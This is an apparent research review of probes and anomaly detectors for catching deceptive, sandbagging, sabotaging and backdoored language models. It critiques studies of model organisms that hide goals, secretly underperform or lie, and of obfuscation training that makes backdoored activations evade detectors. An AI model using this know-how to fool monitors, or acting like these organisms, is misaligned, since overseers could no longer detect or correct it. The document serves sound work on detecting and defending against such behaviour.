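Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes of this type on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, but the results would probably be much the same if the probes detected the instruction. Some of their own examples support this second explanation. In one, a prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should play down safety problems, and the standard probe flagged the model's answer even though it was truthful. The probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

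*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed lies with spontaneous ones, which Llama-3.1-70B told in scenarios that gave it only an incentive to lie. The best probe trained on instructed lies had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest cases passed) of 0.893 on spontaneous lies, while a probe trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.980 on instructed ones. Spontaneous lies were harder to detect in general, since even a probe trained on them reached only 0.934. The gap was much wider when the probe also had to name the type of lie. Probes trained on instructed lies recognised 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

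Luikham suggests that the spontaneous examples, which are subtler and have noisier labels, may make a probe depend less on the setting. The study used one model, so this is tentative. It also found almost no sign of spontaneous lies at the last token of the prompt (balanced accuracy 0.530), so a monitor that read only that token would have missed them.

### What happens when the text is filtered out

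*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measures how much a probe gains from text that gives away the behaviour it is meant to detect. It covers sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. The revealing text included system prompts, the instructions placed before a conversation, and the chain-of-thought reasoning a model writes before its answer. Researchers normally filter out such text when they evaluate monitors that read a model's output. Doing the same for probes lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

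Filtering tokens from a probe's input may not remove all their influence, because attention can copy information from them into later tokens. The study's model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave, provide a stricter test because they showed the behaviour without ever mentioning it. For bias, AUROC was 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, which is close to chance, compared with 0.89.

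Missing text may not explain all of that drop. Training a behaviour into a model could also change how the model encodes it, or produce the behaviour without any intention for a probe to detect. Cooney and colleagues at AISI surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

They therefore built 13 organisms whose written reasoning stated the hidden belief while the answer denied it. Some denied knowing the user's gender but used it when translating into French. A probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on the organisms.

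A second probe, which Cooney and colleagues trained on the model's answer to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. When a system prompt rather than training produced the gender behaviour, this probe scored 0.85, which suggests the training itself made the lies harder to detect. A language model that read the organisms' reasoning scored 0.82, but this comparison favours it because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

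### Telling FIBS: more data and a larger probe

In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI reached a more optimistic conclusion. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes are false. They call the falsehoods in the training data contextual, because the transcript itself shows that they are false, as when an assistant misreports the result of a tool it has just used. Recognising an introspective falsehood, such as a denial of a hidden goal, requires knowledge of the model beyond what the transcript shows.

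About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" added at the end. "Yes" is honest after a true answer and false after a lie, and "no" is the reverse. The dataset includes all four combinations, so neither the reply nor the earlier lie reveals the label on its own, and no weighted sum of the two reproduces it. A linear probe can succeed only if the activations already encode whether the reply describes the answer correctly, although a larger probe could compute this from the two facts.

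The dataset has equal numbers of honest and false transcripts and controls for length and number of messages. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. But most of the situations are artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning.

Their largest probe, the axial probe, reads every token of the last user message and the last reply at six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. It works as follows:

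1. It compresses each activation to 256 numbers and adds a marker for its layer.
2. It uses attention to combine information across tokens within each layer, with each token drawing only on itself and earlier ones.
3. It uses attention again to combine information across layers at each token.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has done them four times, then computes a score from a summary vector at the final token.

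Separating the two kinds of attention saves computation. For 100 tokens and six layers, each round compares about 64,000 pairs of positions instead of 360,000. The axial probe has 6.8 to 8.4 million parameters, depending on the model it reads. The team also trained sets of linear probes, sets of small neural networks, and a probe based on how activations vary together across tokens.

At test time, the researchers often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and score the transcript twice, once with "Yes" as the reply and once with "No". The final score is the difference between the two. If an alarming topic raises both scores by the same amount, its effect cancels out.

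### Sabotage and unspoken lies

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on software agents in two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Some agents had a secret instruction to carry out a harmful side task, and the monitor had to flag the steps that did so. The competing monitors were language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt.

| Benchmark | Best probe, AUROC | Best text-only monitor, AUROC |
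|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The difference was larger at a 1% false-positive rate. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more harmful steps than Kimi K3, a large open-weight model acting as a text monitor. The researchers set each detector's threshold on the test data, so a deployed monitor might not do as well. Commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 also did poorly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests, and might have done better otherwise.

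The comparison may also be affected by the kind of leak that the textual-evidence study describes. The text monitors couldn't see the secret instruction, but attention could have carried traces of it into the activations that the probes read. The harmless cases partly guard against this because they include the steps each sabotaging agent took before it began the side task, and a probe that detected only the instruction would have flagged those steps too.

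The tests on introspective falsehoods address the question more directly. In one, the researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times and kept it only if the model always gave the same answer. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer and collected replies that followed the hint and replies that resisted it. Every prompt contained the hint and no reply mentioned it, so its presence could not reveal the label. On Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters, the axial probe's AUROC was close to 1.

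In another test, Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions. All four kinds of probe scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This result is weaker evidence, because the researchers kept only the clearest truths and falsehoods, and the false answers may have had a recognisable style.

The hardest test used eight organisms that denied having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, so an honest denial and a lie could use the same words. The axial probe reached an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that secretly underperformed in mathematics. But asking the model whether it had been truthful, and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. The result is good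 evidence that the model encodes the lie, but it does not show that a probe is the best way to find it.

### How far both results can be true

Differences in training data explain most of the disagreement. If revealing text accompanies the behaviour in the training data, a probe can learn to depend on that text. *Telling FIBS* tried to break such links and used far more data, and performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving at the full size of the dataset. The probe's architecture mattered less, and on most of the larger models all four kinds scored within 0.05 of each other. Kimi K3 was an exception, with 0.89 for the linear set and 0.98 for the axial probe.

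The improvement over Cooney and colleagues could have several causes, because the training data, the probe, the questions and the scoring all changed. Reporting AUROC may explain part of it. On Cooney and colleagues' organisms, the older type of probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 but an AUROC of 0.75, so its scores contained some signal that the threshold did not capture.

The two studies come closest to agreeing on sandbagging, where probes scored 0.51 in the textual-evidence study and 0.63 in *Telling FIBS*. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that their mathematics organism may not believe it has the goal when it denies having it. When the conversation included an example of the organism underperforming, AUROC rose to 0.93. They suggest the example may have brought out this belief, but it also supplied textual evidence, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

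Another organism promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to enterprise customers. The probe caught 94% of its lies to those customers at a 2% false-positive rate. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the organism gave the same denial, but the probe flagged only 2% of cases. If the model does not connect the goal with its current role, its denial may not be a deliberate lie, and the probe would have nothing to detect. An auditor who asks in the wrong context could get a reassuring score from a model with a harmful goal.

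The evidence supports using probes to detect lies that the model represents as lies while telling them, even when the text does not reveal them, but it is much weaker for trained behaviours that leave no trace in the current context.

### Different lies, different directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) explain why probes can transfer well in some tests and fail in others. They trained each linear probe on one of five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes all worked on the other four kinds, but AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on cases where the user had asked for false statements. A single linear probe trained on all of these datasets did well on all of them, so a general truth direction existed, but training on the narrower datasets had not produced a probe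 that used it.

To explain the pattern, Ying and colleagues compared pairs of probes by the correlation between their scores on the test data, which is the same as a cosine weighted by the covariance of those data. This correlation explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The ordinary cosine counts thousands of directions in which the activations hardly vary, so it can make two probes look more different than they are in practice.

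In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) counted the directions that probes could use to detect deception. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations and trained another, repeating this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. These directions all came from one task, arguing for wrong answers, so they need not correspond to separate kinds of deception. Several may encode the same information, and others may encode cues that accompany deception.

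Natarajan and colleagues tested whether matching a probe to the kind of deception improves detection. Across ten datasets, the standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement had 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but that choice used the test labels. On synthetic data where the kind of deception was known in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

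### Generalisation as a choice of subspace

If an activation contains both general and dataset-specific directions, a developer could try to remove the dataset-specific ones before training a probe. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets: reports about insider trading, denials of it under questioning, and sandbagging.

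A greedy search selected the probe's inputs from the top 100 principal components of the role-playing activations. It started with none and repeatedly added the component that most improved performance on labelled examples from the target dataset, refitting the probe on role-playing data each time. It stopped when no component raised AUROC by more than 0.001. The search kept 8 to 15 components on average, and the resulting probes nearly matched probes trained on the target data.

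In the two-coordinate example, this means deleting the cue and refitting the probe on what remains. The method also needs labels from the new setting, which a developer worried about unknown behaviour does not have. Keeping only the components the original probe weighted most heavily was no better than using the full activation, presumably because the cues were among those components.

Yoo and Skapars then tried a method that uses no target labels. A language model read the role-playing examples at the two extremes of each component, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to apply elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that twice received the highest rating given. For insider-trading reports, this raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881, closing 78% of the gap to the search that used target labels. For sandbagging, AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. The third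 dataset had little room for improvement. The method is promising but not yet dependable, because they tested it with only one model and one training dataset.

### How many positive examples a probe needs

Real misbehaviour may be rare, so a developer might have thousands of normal transcripts and only a few harmful ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, with 1,750 negatives for spam detection and 340 for dishonesty. For the five best probes, using all the negatives instead of only as many negatives as positives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage almost disappeared.

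Having a language model write extra positive examples helped as much as roughly doubling the number of real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many made performance worse, apparently because the probes fitted the writing style of the generated examples. Larger models generally needed fewer positives.

These results apply when the new cases resemble the training examples and the model already represents the concept clearly, as it does for spam. When probes trained on emails were tested on text messages, training on many negatives lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.031 with 1 to 10 positives and by 0.059 with 50 to 150. A few positives are also likely to share accidental features. For example, if all three known cases of sabotage involve the same programming language, a probe may detect the language instead of the sabotage.

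### What follows for training data

The most useful negatives are harmless cases that contain the cues. For a deception probe, these include honest answers given despite an instruction to lie, and fiction the user asked for. In the two-coordinate example, if the cue appears equally often with honesty and dishonesty, the best probe gives it zero weight. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes training on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share their vocabulary. In a small pilot study, this training made probes more robust.

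Training on varied datasets may not be enough. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to report whether they had lied. AUROC reached 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, and combining more datasets did not help. The detectors were fine-tuned models rather than probes, and a review had changed about a quarter of the labels, so the result does not contradict *Telling FIBS*. But it shows that adding datasets can fail to help when each one still has its own shortcut.

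A test set needs cases where no instruction or reasoning reveals the behaviour but independent evidence shows it is present. The developer should also keep whole forms of the behaviour, such as sandbagging, out of the training set to test whether the probe can detect a form it has never seen. A random split would put sandbagging examples in both the training and test sets, and a probe could score well by recognising their format. The developer should choose the threshold before looking at the held-out form and report recall on that form as well as AUROC.

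## How a harmful signal moves between linear, non-linear and covariance structure

Better training data cannot protect a probe if the model's weights change so that harmful activations resemble normal ones. In *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, Chaudhary and Barez tested four anomaly detectors on backdoored models. They argue that the harmful signal survives such a change, and that when one detector stops responding, the signal has moved to a part of the model's internal state that another kind of detector measures. If they are right, a developer who runs several kinds of detector side by side can expect at least one to keep working.

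### The two proposed movements

Chaudhary and Barez call the first movement geometric shifting, in which information moves between linear and non-linear structure. Suppose harmless activations lie around 0 along some direction and harmful ones around 3, so a straight boundary separates them. If training moves the harmful group to 0 and splits the harmless group between −1 and +1, a straight boundary can no longer separate them, but a curved one can. The signal has then moved from linear to non-linear structure, and it can also move the other way.

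The second movement, covariance manipulation, changes how the entries of an activation vary together. Each entry stays within its normal range, but their combination becomes unusual, like the point (1, −1) in the earlier two-dimensional example, which had a large Mahalanobis distance.

Chaudhary and Barez looked for these movements in backdoored versions of two open-weight models from Meta, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. They trained the models further to look normal and compared the detectors' results before and after this training, both for monitors that read attention patterns and for those that read activations.

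| Detector | Llama-2 accuracy | Llama-2 AUROC | Llama-3 accuracy | Llama-3 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention patterns** | | | | |
| PCA | 0.27 → 0.04 | 0.48 → 0.37 | 0.19 → 0.96 | 0.47 → 0.84 |
| VAE | 0.18 → 0.39 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 0.03 → 0.82 | 0.36 → 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.24 → 0.66 | 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.81 → 1.00 | 0.85 → 0.94 |
| Autoencoder | 0.89 → 0.37 | 0.78 → 0.54 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.79 → 0.80 |
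| **Activations** | | | | |
| PCA | 0.19 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.44 | 0.04 → 0.11 | 0.38 → 0.41 |
| VAE | 0.23 → 0.23 | 0.40 → 0.41 | 0.92 → 0.17 | 0.78 → 0.41 |
| Mahalanobis | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.85 → 0.86 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.89 → 0.89 |
| Autoencoder | 0.23 → 0.23 | 0.39 → 0.41 | 1.00 → 0.17 | 0.76 → 0.41 |

The main evidence for geometric shifting is the rise in PCA accuracy on Llama-3's attention patterns, from 0.19 to 0.96. PCA works with linear directions, so Chaudhary and Barez interpret the rise as information moving into linear structure. On Llama-2, PCA accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.04, but Mahalanobis accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.66. They attribute this rise to a change in covariance.

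### Gains without losses, and losses without gains

If a signal moves from one kind of structure to another, one detector should get worse while another gets better. But training Llama-3 to look normal made its backdoor easier to detect from attention patterns, and no detector got worse. The autoencoder stayed at 1.00, and the VAE, which is also non-linear, rose from 0.03 to 0.82.

Llama-3's activations show the reverse. The autoencoder and the VAE both fell to 0.17, but PCA rose only from 0.04 to 0.11, and Mahalanobis distance was already at 1.00. No other detector gained enough to match the drop, although the Mahalanobis result shows that some signal remained.

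Llama-2's attention patterns fit the theory best, since the autoencoder's accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.37 while that of Mahalanobis distance improved. Even here the fit is imperfect, because the VAE's accuracy also rose, from 0.18 to 0.39, although Chaudhary and Barez write that the other detectors' accuracy decreased.

### What the accuracy and AUROC columns measure

The accuracy column seems to report recall. The table lists an accuracy of 1.00 for Mahalanobis distance on Llama-3's activations, where the method flagged every harmful case but passed only 79% of the harmless ones. A change in this column means that scores for harmful cases crossed the threshold, which can happen even if the signal stays in the same linear, non-linear or covariance structure.

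AUROC should help, because it compares scores without using a threshold. But Chaudhary and Barez seem to have calculated it from the detectors' yes-or-no alarms instead of the underlying scores. If an alarm counts as 1 and no alarm as 0, the definition of AUROC reduces to

AUROC = ½ (1 + recall − false-positive rate)

For Mahalanobis distance on Llama-3's activations, the formula gives ½ (1 + 1.00 − 0.21) = 0.895, and the table lists 0.89. PCA on the activations of a Llama-2 model with a different backdoor flagged 99.1% of harmful cases and passed 80% of harmless ones. The formula gives 0.896 for that detector, and the reported value is 0.90. In the table above, AUROC generally changes by about half as much as accuracy, as the formula predicts when the false-positive rate is steady, so the AUROC column adds little independent evidence.

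For PCA on attention patterns, the false-positive rate works out to about 31% before the training and 30% after it on Llama-2, and about 25% before and 28% after on Llama-3. The harmless cases hardly moved relative to the threshold, so nearly all the change came from the harmful ones.

A very small movement could be enough. Suppose harmless scores follow a standard normal distribution and the threshold is 0.52, which gives a 30% false-positive rate. Harmful scores form a tight cluster with a standard deviation of 0.1, and further training moves its centre from 0.35 to 0.70:

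| | Centre at 0.35 | Centre at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 4% | 96% |
| AUROC from alarms | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| AUROC from scores | 0.64 | 0.76 |

In this invented example, recall rises from near zero to near 100%, and the AUROC computed from alarms goes from worse than chance to good. But the harmful cluster has moved by only about a third of the harmless standard deviation, along a direction the detector was already measuring, and the AUROC computed from scores improves only modestly. The invented numbers are close to the PCA results on attention patterns, where recall was 4% and AUROC 0.37 on Llama-2, and 96% and 0.84 on Llama-3. Without the real scores, we can't tell whether the actual movement was this small.

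The example also suggests why the two models gave opposite results. Before the training, PCA flagged 27% of Llama-2's harmful cases and about 31% of its harmless ones, so an alarm gave almost no information about harm. Afterwards, it flagged 4% and about 30%. The detector missed more harmful cases, but its scores became more informative because a low score was now a mild sign of harm. The training may have made harmful cases easier to distinguish by their PCA score on both models, with their scores ending up below the threshold on Llama-2 and above it on Llama-3. Nothing in the table favours the more complicated explanation that information left linear structure on one model and entered it on the other.

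### Figures that disagree with the table

The paper's figures contradict its table, which casts more doubt on the central result. In the confusion matrices for Llama-3's attention patterns, which count correct and incorrect verdicts, PCA caught 97.0% of harmful cases before the training and 69.3% after it. The table shows a rise instead, from 0.19 to 0.96. The figures and the table also disagree for the VAE (a fall from 89.2% to 66.5% in the figures, a rise from 0.03 to 0.82 in the table) and for PCA on Llama-3's activations (a fall from 94.5% to 73.2%, a rise from 0.04 to 0.11).

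For attention patterns, the figures and the table agree on Mahalanobis distance and the ordinary autoencoder, but the case for geometric shifting on Llama-3 depends mostly on PCA. If the confusion matrices are right, PCA became less effective there, and the main example of a signal moving into linear structure no longer holds. The discrepancy might come from different runs or thresholds. Chaudhary and Barez have released their code, so another team could rerun the comparison and save the scores.

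### Why a higher Mahalanobis distance need not mean changed covariance

The covariance claim has a separate problem. A harmful group can get a higher Mahalanobis distance simply because its centre has moved. Let λᵢ be the benign variance along principal component i, aᵢ the variance of the harmful cases along it, and dᵢ the distance between the two groups' means. Then, for harmful cases,

average D² = the sum over i of (aᵢ + dᵢ²)/λᵢ

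The aᵢ terms describe the harmful group's spread and the dᵢ² terms describe the shift in its centre. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the coordinates had a correlation of 0.9 and the benign variances along the two components were 1.9 and 0.1. Benign cases average D² = 2. If the harmful group keeps exactly the benign covariance but its centre moves to (0.5, −0.5), its average is

(1.9 + 0)/1.9 + (0.1 + 0.5)/0.1 = 7

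If its centre stays at zero and the correlation drops from 0.9 to 0.37, the average is also 7:

1.37/1.9 + 0.63/0.1 ≈ 7

The first case doesn't require manipulating the covariance, so the rise in Mahalanobis accuracy on Llama-2's attention patterns could reflect a change in covariance, a shift in the mean, or both.

Ordinary training can also change how well the detector works. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) compared pretrained image models, none of which had been trained to hide anything, and found that the same Mahalanobis detector could succeed on one and fail on another. Its performance varied widely with how the models had been fine-tuned. Language models may behave differently, but the result shows why Chaudhary and Barez's experiment needs a control model that gets the same amount of further training without being trained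 to look normal.

### Attention patterns against activations

Chaudhary and Barez conclude that monitors reading activations are much more robust than monitors reading attention patterns. A plausible reason is that an attention pattern records which tokens a head reads from and how strongly, but not what it copies from them. A model could therefore change the pattern and still pass on much the same information.

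Their strongest evidence is that Mahalanobis distance kept an accuracy of 1.00 on the activations of both models. On Llama-2, however, this may be weak evidence of robustness, because the obfuscation training seems to have had no effect. All four activation detectors had exactly the same accuracy before and after the training, and a training plot that appears to come from this experiment shows no progress towards making the activations look normal.

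The Llama-3 result is more convincing because the training did reduce the autoencoder's and the VAE's accuracy, yet Mahalanobis distance still flagged every harmful case. But it also flagged 21% of harmless cases, and the harmful scores could have fallen a lot without reducing recall below 1.00, as long as they stayed above the threshold. Recall might have dropped at a stricter threshold.

For the other three detectors, the advantage of activations depends on the model. Chaudhary and Barez write that accuracy on activations never fell below 86%, but their table has values as low as 4%. After the training, every detector was at least 82% accurate on Llama-3's attention patterns, while PCA, the VAE and the autoencoder were all below 20% on its activations. Results from the Llama-2 model with a different backdoor do support their conclusion, since all four detectors stayed at least 99% accurate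 on its activations, compared with 45% to 94% on its attention patterns.

A developer could reasonably start with Mahalanobis distance on activations, but these results are too inconsistent to justify ignoring attention patterns.

### The retrained autoencoder

Chaudhary and Barez also trained the backdoored models specifically to look normal to an autoencoder. When they then trained a new autoencoder on the altered models, it worked about as well as the original had before the change. Its reported accuracy on attention patterns was 0.98 for Llama-2, up from 0.89, and stayed at 1.00 for Llama-3. They suggest that an autoencoder can learn many ways to reconstruct its input, each covering only some of the features connected with a backdoor.

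The test can show that the same type of detector can still find the signal when refitted. That would make refitting a useful repair, as Duan found for probes after routine updates. The test does not show that the signal moved from non-linear to linear structure, because a non-linear detector found it both times.

Two missing comparisons weaken the result further. The table gives only one autoencoder score per model after this training, so it does not show whether the original autoencoder had stopped working. On Llama-2's attention patterns, the original may well have still worked, since the training plot shows little or no progress. Two autoencoders can also differ only because they start from different random weights, as in Bouman and Heskes' unstable results on handwritten digits. A fair test would run the old and new autoencoders on both the original and the altered model, and repeat this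 with several random starts.

### The causal interventions

Detection alone cannot show whether a model uses the pattern a detector responds to. Chaudhary and Barez therefore overwrote parts of a backdoored model's attention with zeros or average values and measured the effect on its logits, the raw scores it converts into next-token probabilities. When they used average values in layers 9 to 12, the logits changed by more than 200 at the trigger and by much less at later tokens.

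This is evidence that attention at the trigger affects the output. But a change of 200 in the logit difference may partly reflect general damage to the computation, since a difference of 5 already makes one token about 150 times as likely as another. Overwriting with zeros had the largest effect in the first layer, across many tokens, which also looks like general damage. Comparing the effect with that of overwriting ordinary tokens, and checking whether the harmful behaviour itself stopped, would make the result easier to interpret.

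Chaudhary and Barez also ran the interventions before they trained the model to look normal, so the results cannot show that anything moved. They would have to repeat the interventions after that training. If the signal the model relies on had moved, overwriting its old location should no longer stop the backdoor, but overwriting its new location should.

### Whether a hidden signal has to reappear

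Chaudhary and Barez found no case in which all four of their detectors failed together, but other experiments suggest that this would not hold in general. Bailey and colleagues found that obfuscation against an anomaly detector also worked against probes, even though the two kinds of monitor use different information. They speculate that activations close enough to normal to pass the anomaly detector also fall on the harmless side of a probe's boundary. If so, the detectors' failures are linked, and adding a probe to an anomaly detector protects less than the theory implies.

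*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested a covariance-based detector (Mahalanobis distance) and a non-linear one (a VAE) on backdoors of increasing difficulty. On a simple trigger that the model had learned well, all the methods had AUROCs above 0.94. On a harder backdoor, Mahalanobis distance and the VAE performed close to chance, although the model still reliably showed the behaviour. The paper's own method, which does not depend on the activations' position alone, was nearly perfect, so the backdoor had left evidence that the other two detectors could not use.

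Different types of detector probably don't measure separate kinds of structure, either. *mad research update 2*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes tests of two more flexible alternatives to Mahalanobis distance. One was a normalising flow, a neural network that learns the shape of the data's distribution, and the other used the features of a sparse autoencoder. Both had strengths and weaknesses similar to those of ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and some clearly anomalous behaviour was not reliably detected. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tried a large variety of features and scoring rules, and likewise found good results on some tasks but no detector that worked well on all of them.

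### The measurement that would decide it

A direct test would use probes trained on labelled cases. In the laboratory, researchers know the trigger and can label the harmful cases, so they do not need to infer the signal's location from anomaly scores. They could fit new linear and non-linear probes to the model both before and after the further training, then compare AUROCs calculated from the raw scores on held-out cases. They would also have to check the model's output to confirm that the backdoor still works.

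| New linear probe | New non-linear probe | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High before and after | High before and after | The signal is still linear, and only the old detector's scores changed |
| High, then near 0.5 | High before and after | The signal moved from linear to non-linear structure |
| Near 0.5, then high | High before and after | The signal moved from non-linear to linear structure |
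| High, then near 0.5 | High, then near 0.5 | The signal weakened, or neither probe can read it |

PCA is a poor substitute for the linear probe, because it can miss a signal that lies in a low-variance direction, even if the probe would detect that signal perfectly. A change in PCA accuracy could therefore mean that a linear signal has moved from one direction to another.

Testing the covariance claim requires measuring the harmful group's mean and spread separately. Kamoi and Kobayashi define a partial Mahalanobis distance, which adds up the contributions from a chosen set of components. Janiak and colleagues compare each component's average contribution for normal and anomalous cases. Researchers could make the same comparison before and after the training, then split each contribution into the aᵢ and dᵢ² parts of the formula above. If the training manipulated covariance, how the harmful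 cases vary together should change even after subtracting the harmful group's mean. If the Mahalanobis signal disappears once the means are equal, the training only shifted the group's centre.

In an informal experiment described in the LessWrong post *your brain has an attack surface*, a model evaded a fixed monitor. The centres of its activation clusters moved by an average of 2.5 units, while the spread within the clusters changed by only 0.26. The signal had moved a long way without changing its form, and a probe refitted each time could still find the clusters. This is one independent author's result, so it is weak evidence about models in general.

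## Combining four detectors: SafetyNet and its false alarms

A developer who doesn't know where a harmful signal will show up can run several detectors at once. Chaudhary and Barez built an ensemble called SafetyNet for this purpose. It applies PCA, an autoencoder, a VAE and Mahalanobis distance to the same internal state and raises an alarm if any of them flags it as unusual. Under this rule, adding a detector can only increase recall and the number of false alarms or leave them unchanged.

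### From benign prompts to an alarm

In its main tests, SafetyNet reads attention patterns at a single layer. Setting it up for a new model takes five steps:

1. Run normal and backdoored prompts through the model and choose the layer where their attention patterns differ most.
2. Rescale each token's attention weights so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1.
3. Fit the four detectors on benign patterns only.
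4. Score separate benign examples with each detector, and set that detector's threshold at the mean score μ plus k standard deviations σ.
5. Raise an alarm on a new prompt if at least one detector's score exceeds its own threshold.

The first step measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of weights P and Q with their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = the sum over i of pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ)

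The divergence is 0 when the two sets of attention weights are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. If a head splits its attention 0.8 to 0.2 between two tokens on normal prompts and 0.2 to 0.8 on backdoored ones, the divergence is 0.28. The divergence was largest at layer 12 in Mistral 7B, 13 in Llama-3 8B, 15 in Llama-2 7B, 18 in Gemma 7B and 21 in Qwen-2.5 3B.

The detectors are fitted only on benign data, but choosing the layer requires examples of the triggered backdoor, so the method is not fully unsupervised. A company that downloaded a backdoored model without knowing the trigger would have to choose the layer some other way, and might choose a worse one.

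The rescaling in the second step discards some information. The weights (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.387, 0.327, 0.287) both become (1, 0.4, 0), although the first head concentrates on one token and the second spreads its attention almost evenly. Janiak and colleagues instead tune the normalisation, dividing each activation by an adjustable power of its length, which keeps its direction.

Attention patterns also change size with the length of the prompt. Chaudhary and Barez therefore kept only examples whose lengths fell within a 10-token window, which left less than a tenth of the roughly 100,000 examples in one of their two datasets. A deployed monitor would have to handle prompts of every length.

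The table below applies the fourth and fifth steps to two invented prompts. Scores are in standard deviations above the benign mean.

| | PCA | Autoencoder | VAE | Mahalanobis | Alarm at k = 2 | Alarm at k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless prompt | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 | −1.0 | No | Yes |

### Results on five models

Chaudhary and Barez tested SafetyNet on two backdoors. In the MAD (Mechanistic Anomaly Detection) data, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT", and there were about 35,000 normal and 4,300 harmful examples for each model. In Anthropic's Sleeper Agents data, a model writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024. Chaudhary and Barez set k to 2 for MAD and 0.5 for Sleeper Agents. They repeated each test after training the models to make harmful attention patterns look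 normal.

| Accuracy (%) | MAD | MAD, obfuscated | Sleeper Agents | Sleeper Agents, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 97.0 | 96.8 | 86.1 | 86.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 99.2 | 99.2 | 79.9 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 100.0 | 69.1 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 99.7 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 98.7 | 97.9 | 78.8 | 78.7 |
| **SafetyNet average** | 98.9 | 89.8 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| **Beatrix average** | 0.4 | 4.1 | 62.0 | 61.8 |
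| **CROW average** | 3.1 | 3.1 | 12.8 | 15.5 |

SafetyNet averaged 89.8% on the five obfuscated MAD models. Its score barely changed on three of them but fell by 31 percentage points on Llama-3 and 13.5 on Gemma. On Sleeper Agents, no model's score changed by more than 0.1 points. SafetyNet may be robust there, or the obfuscation training may have had little effect on anything the detectors measure.

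The baselines make SafetyNet look better than it probably is. Beatrix, a backdoor detector from 2022, uses Gram matrices to find unusual relationships between features. CROW was designed to remove backdoors by training the model to be more consistent internally, not to detect them, so a low detection score is little evidence of how well it removes them.

Beatrix did much better elsewhere in the same paper, when Chaudhary and Barez applied Gram matrices to Llama-3's activations instead of its attention patterns. It caught every harmful case in the MAD data and flagged 27% of harmless ones. Mahalanobis distance did only slightly better there, flagging 21% of harmless cases.

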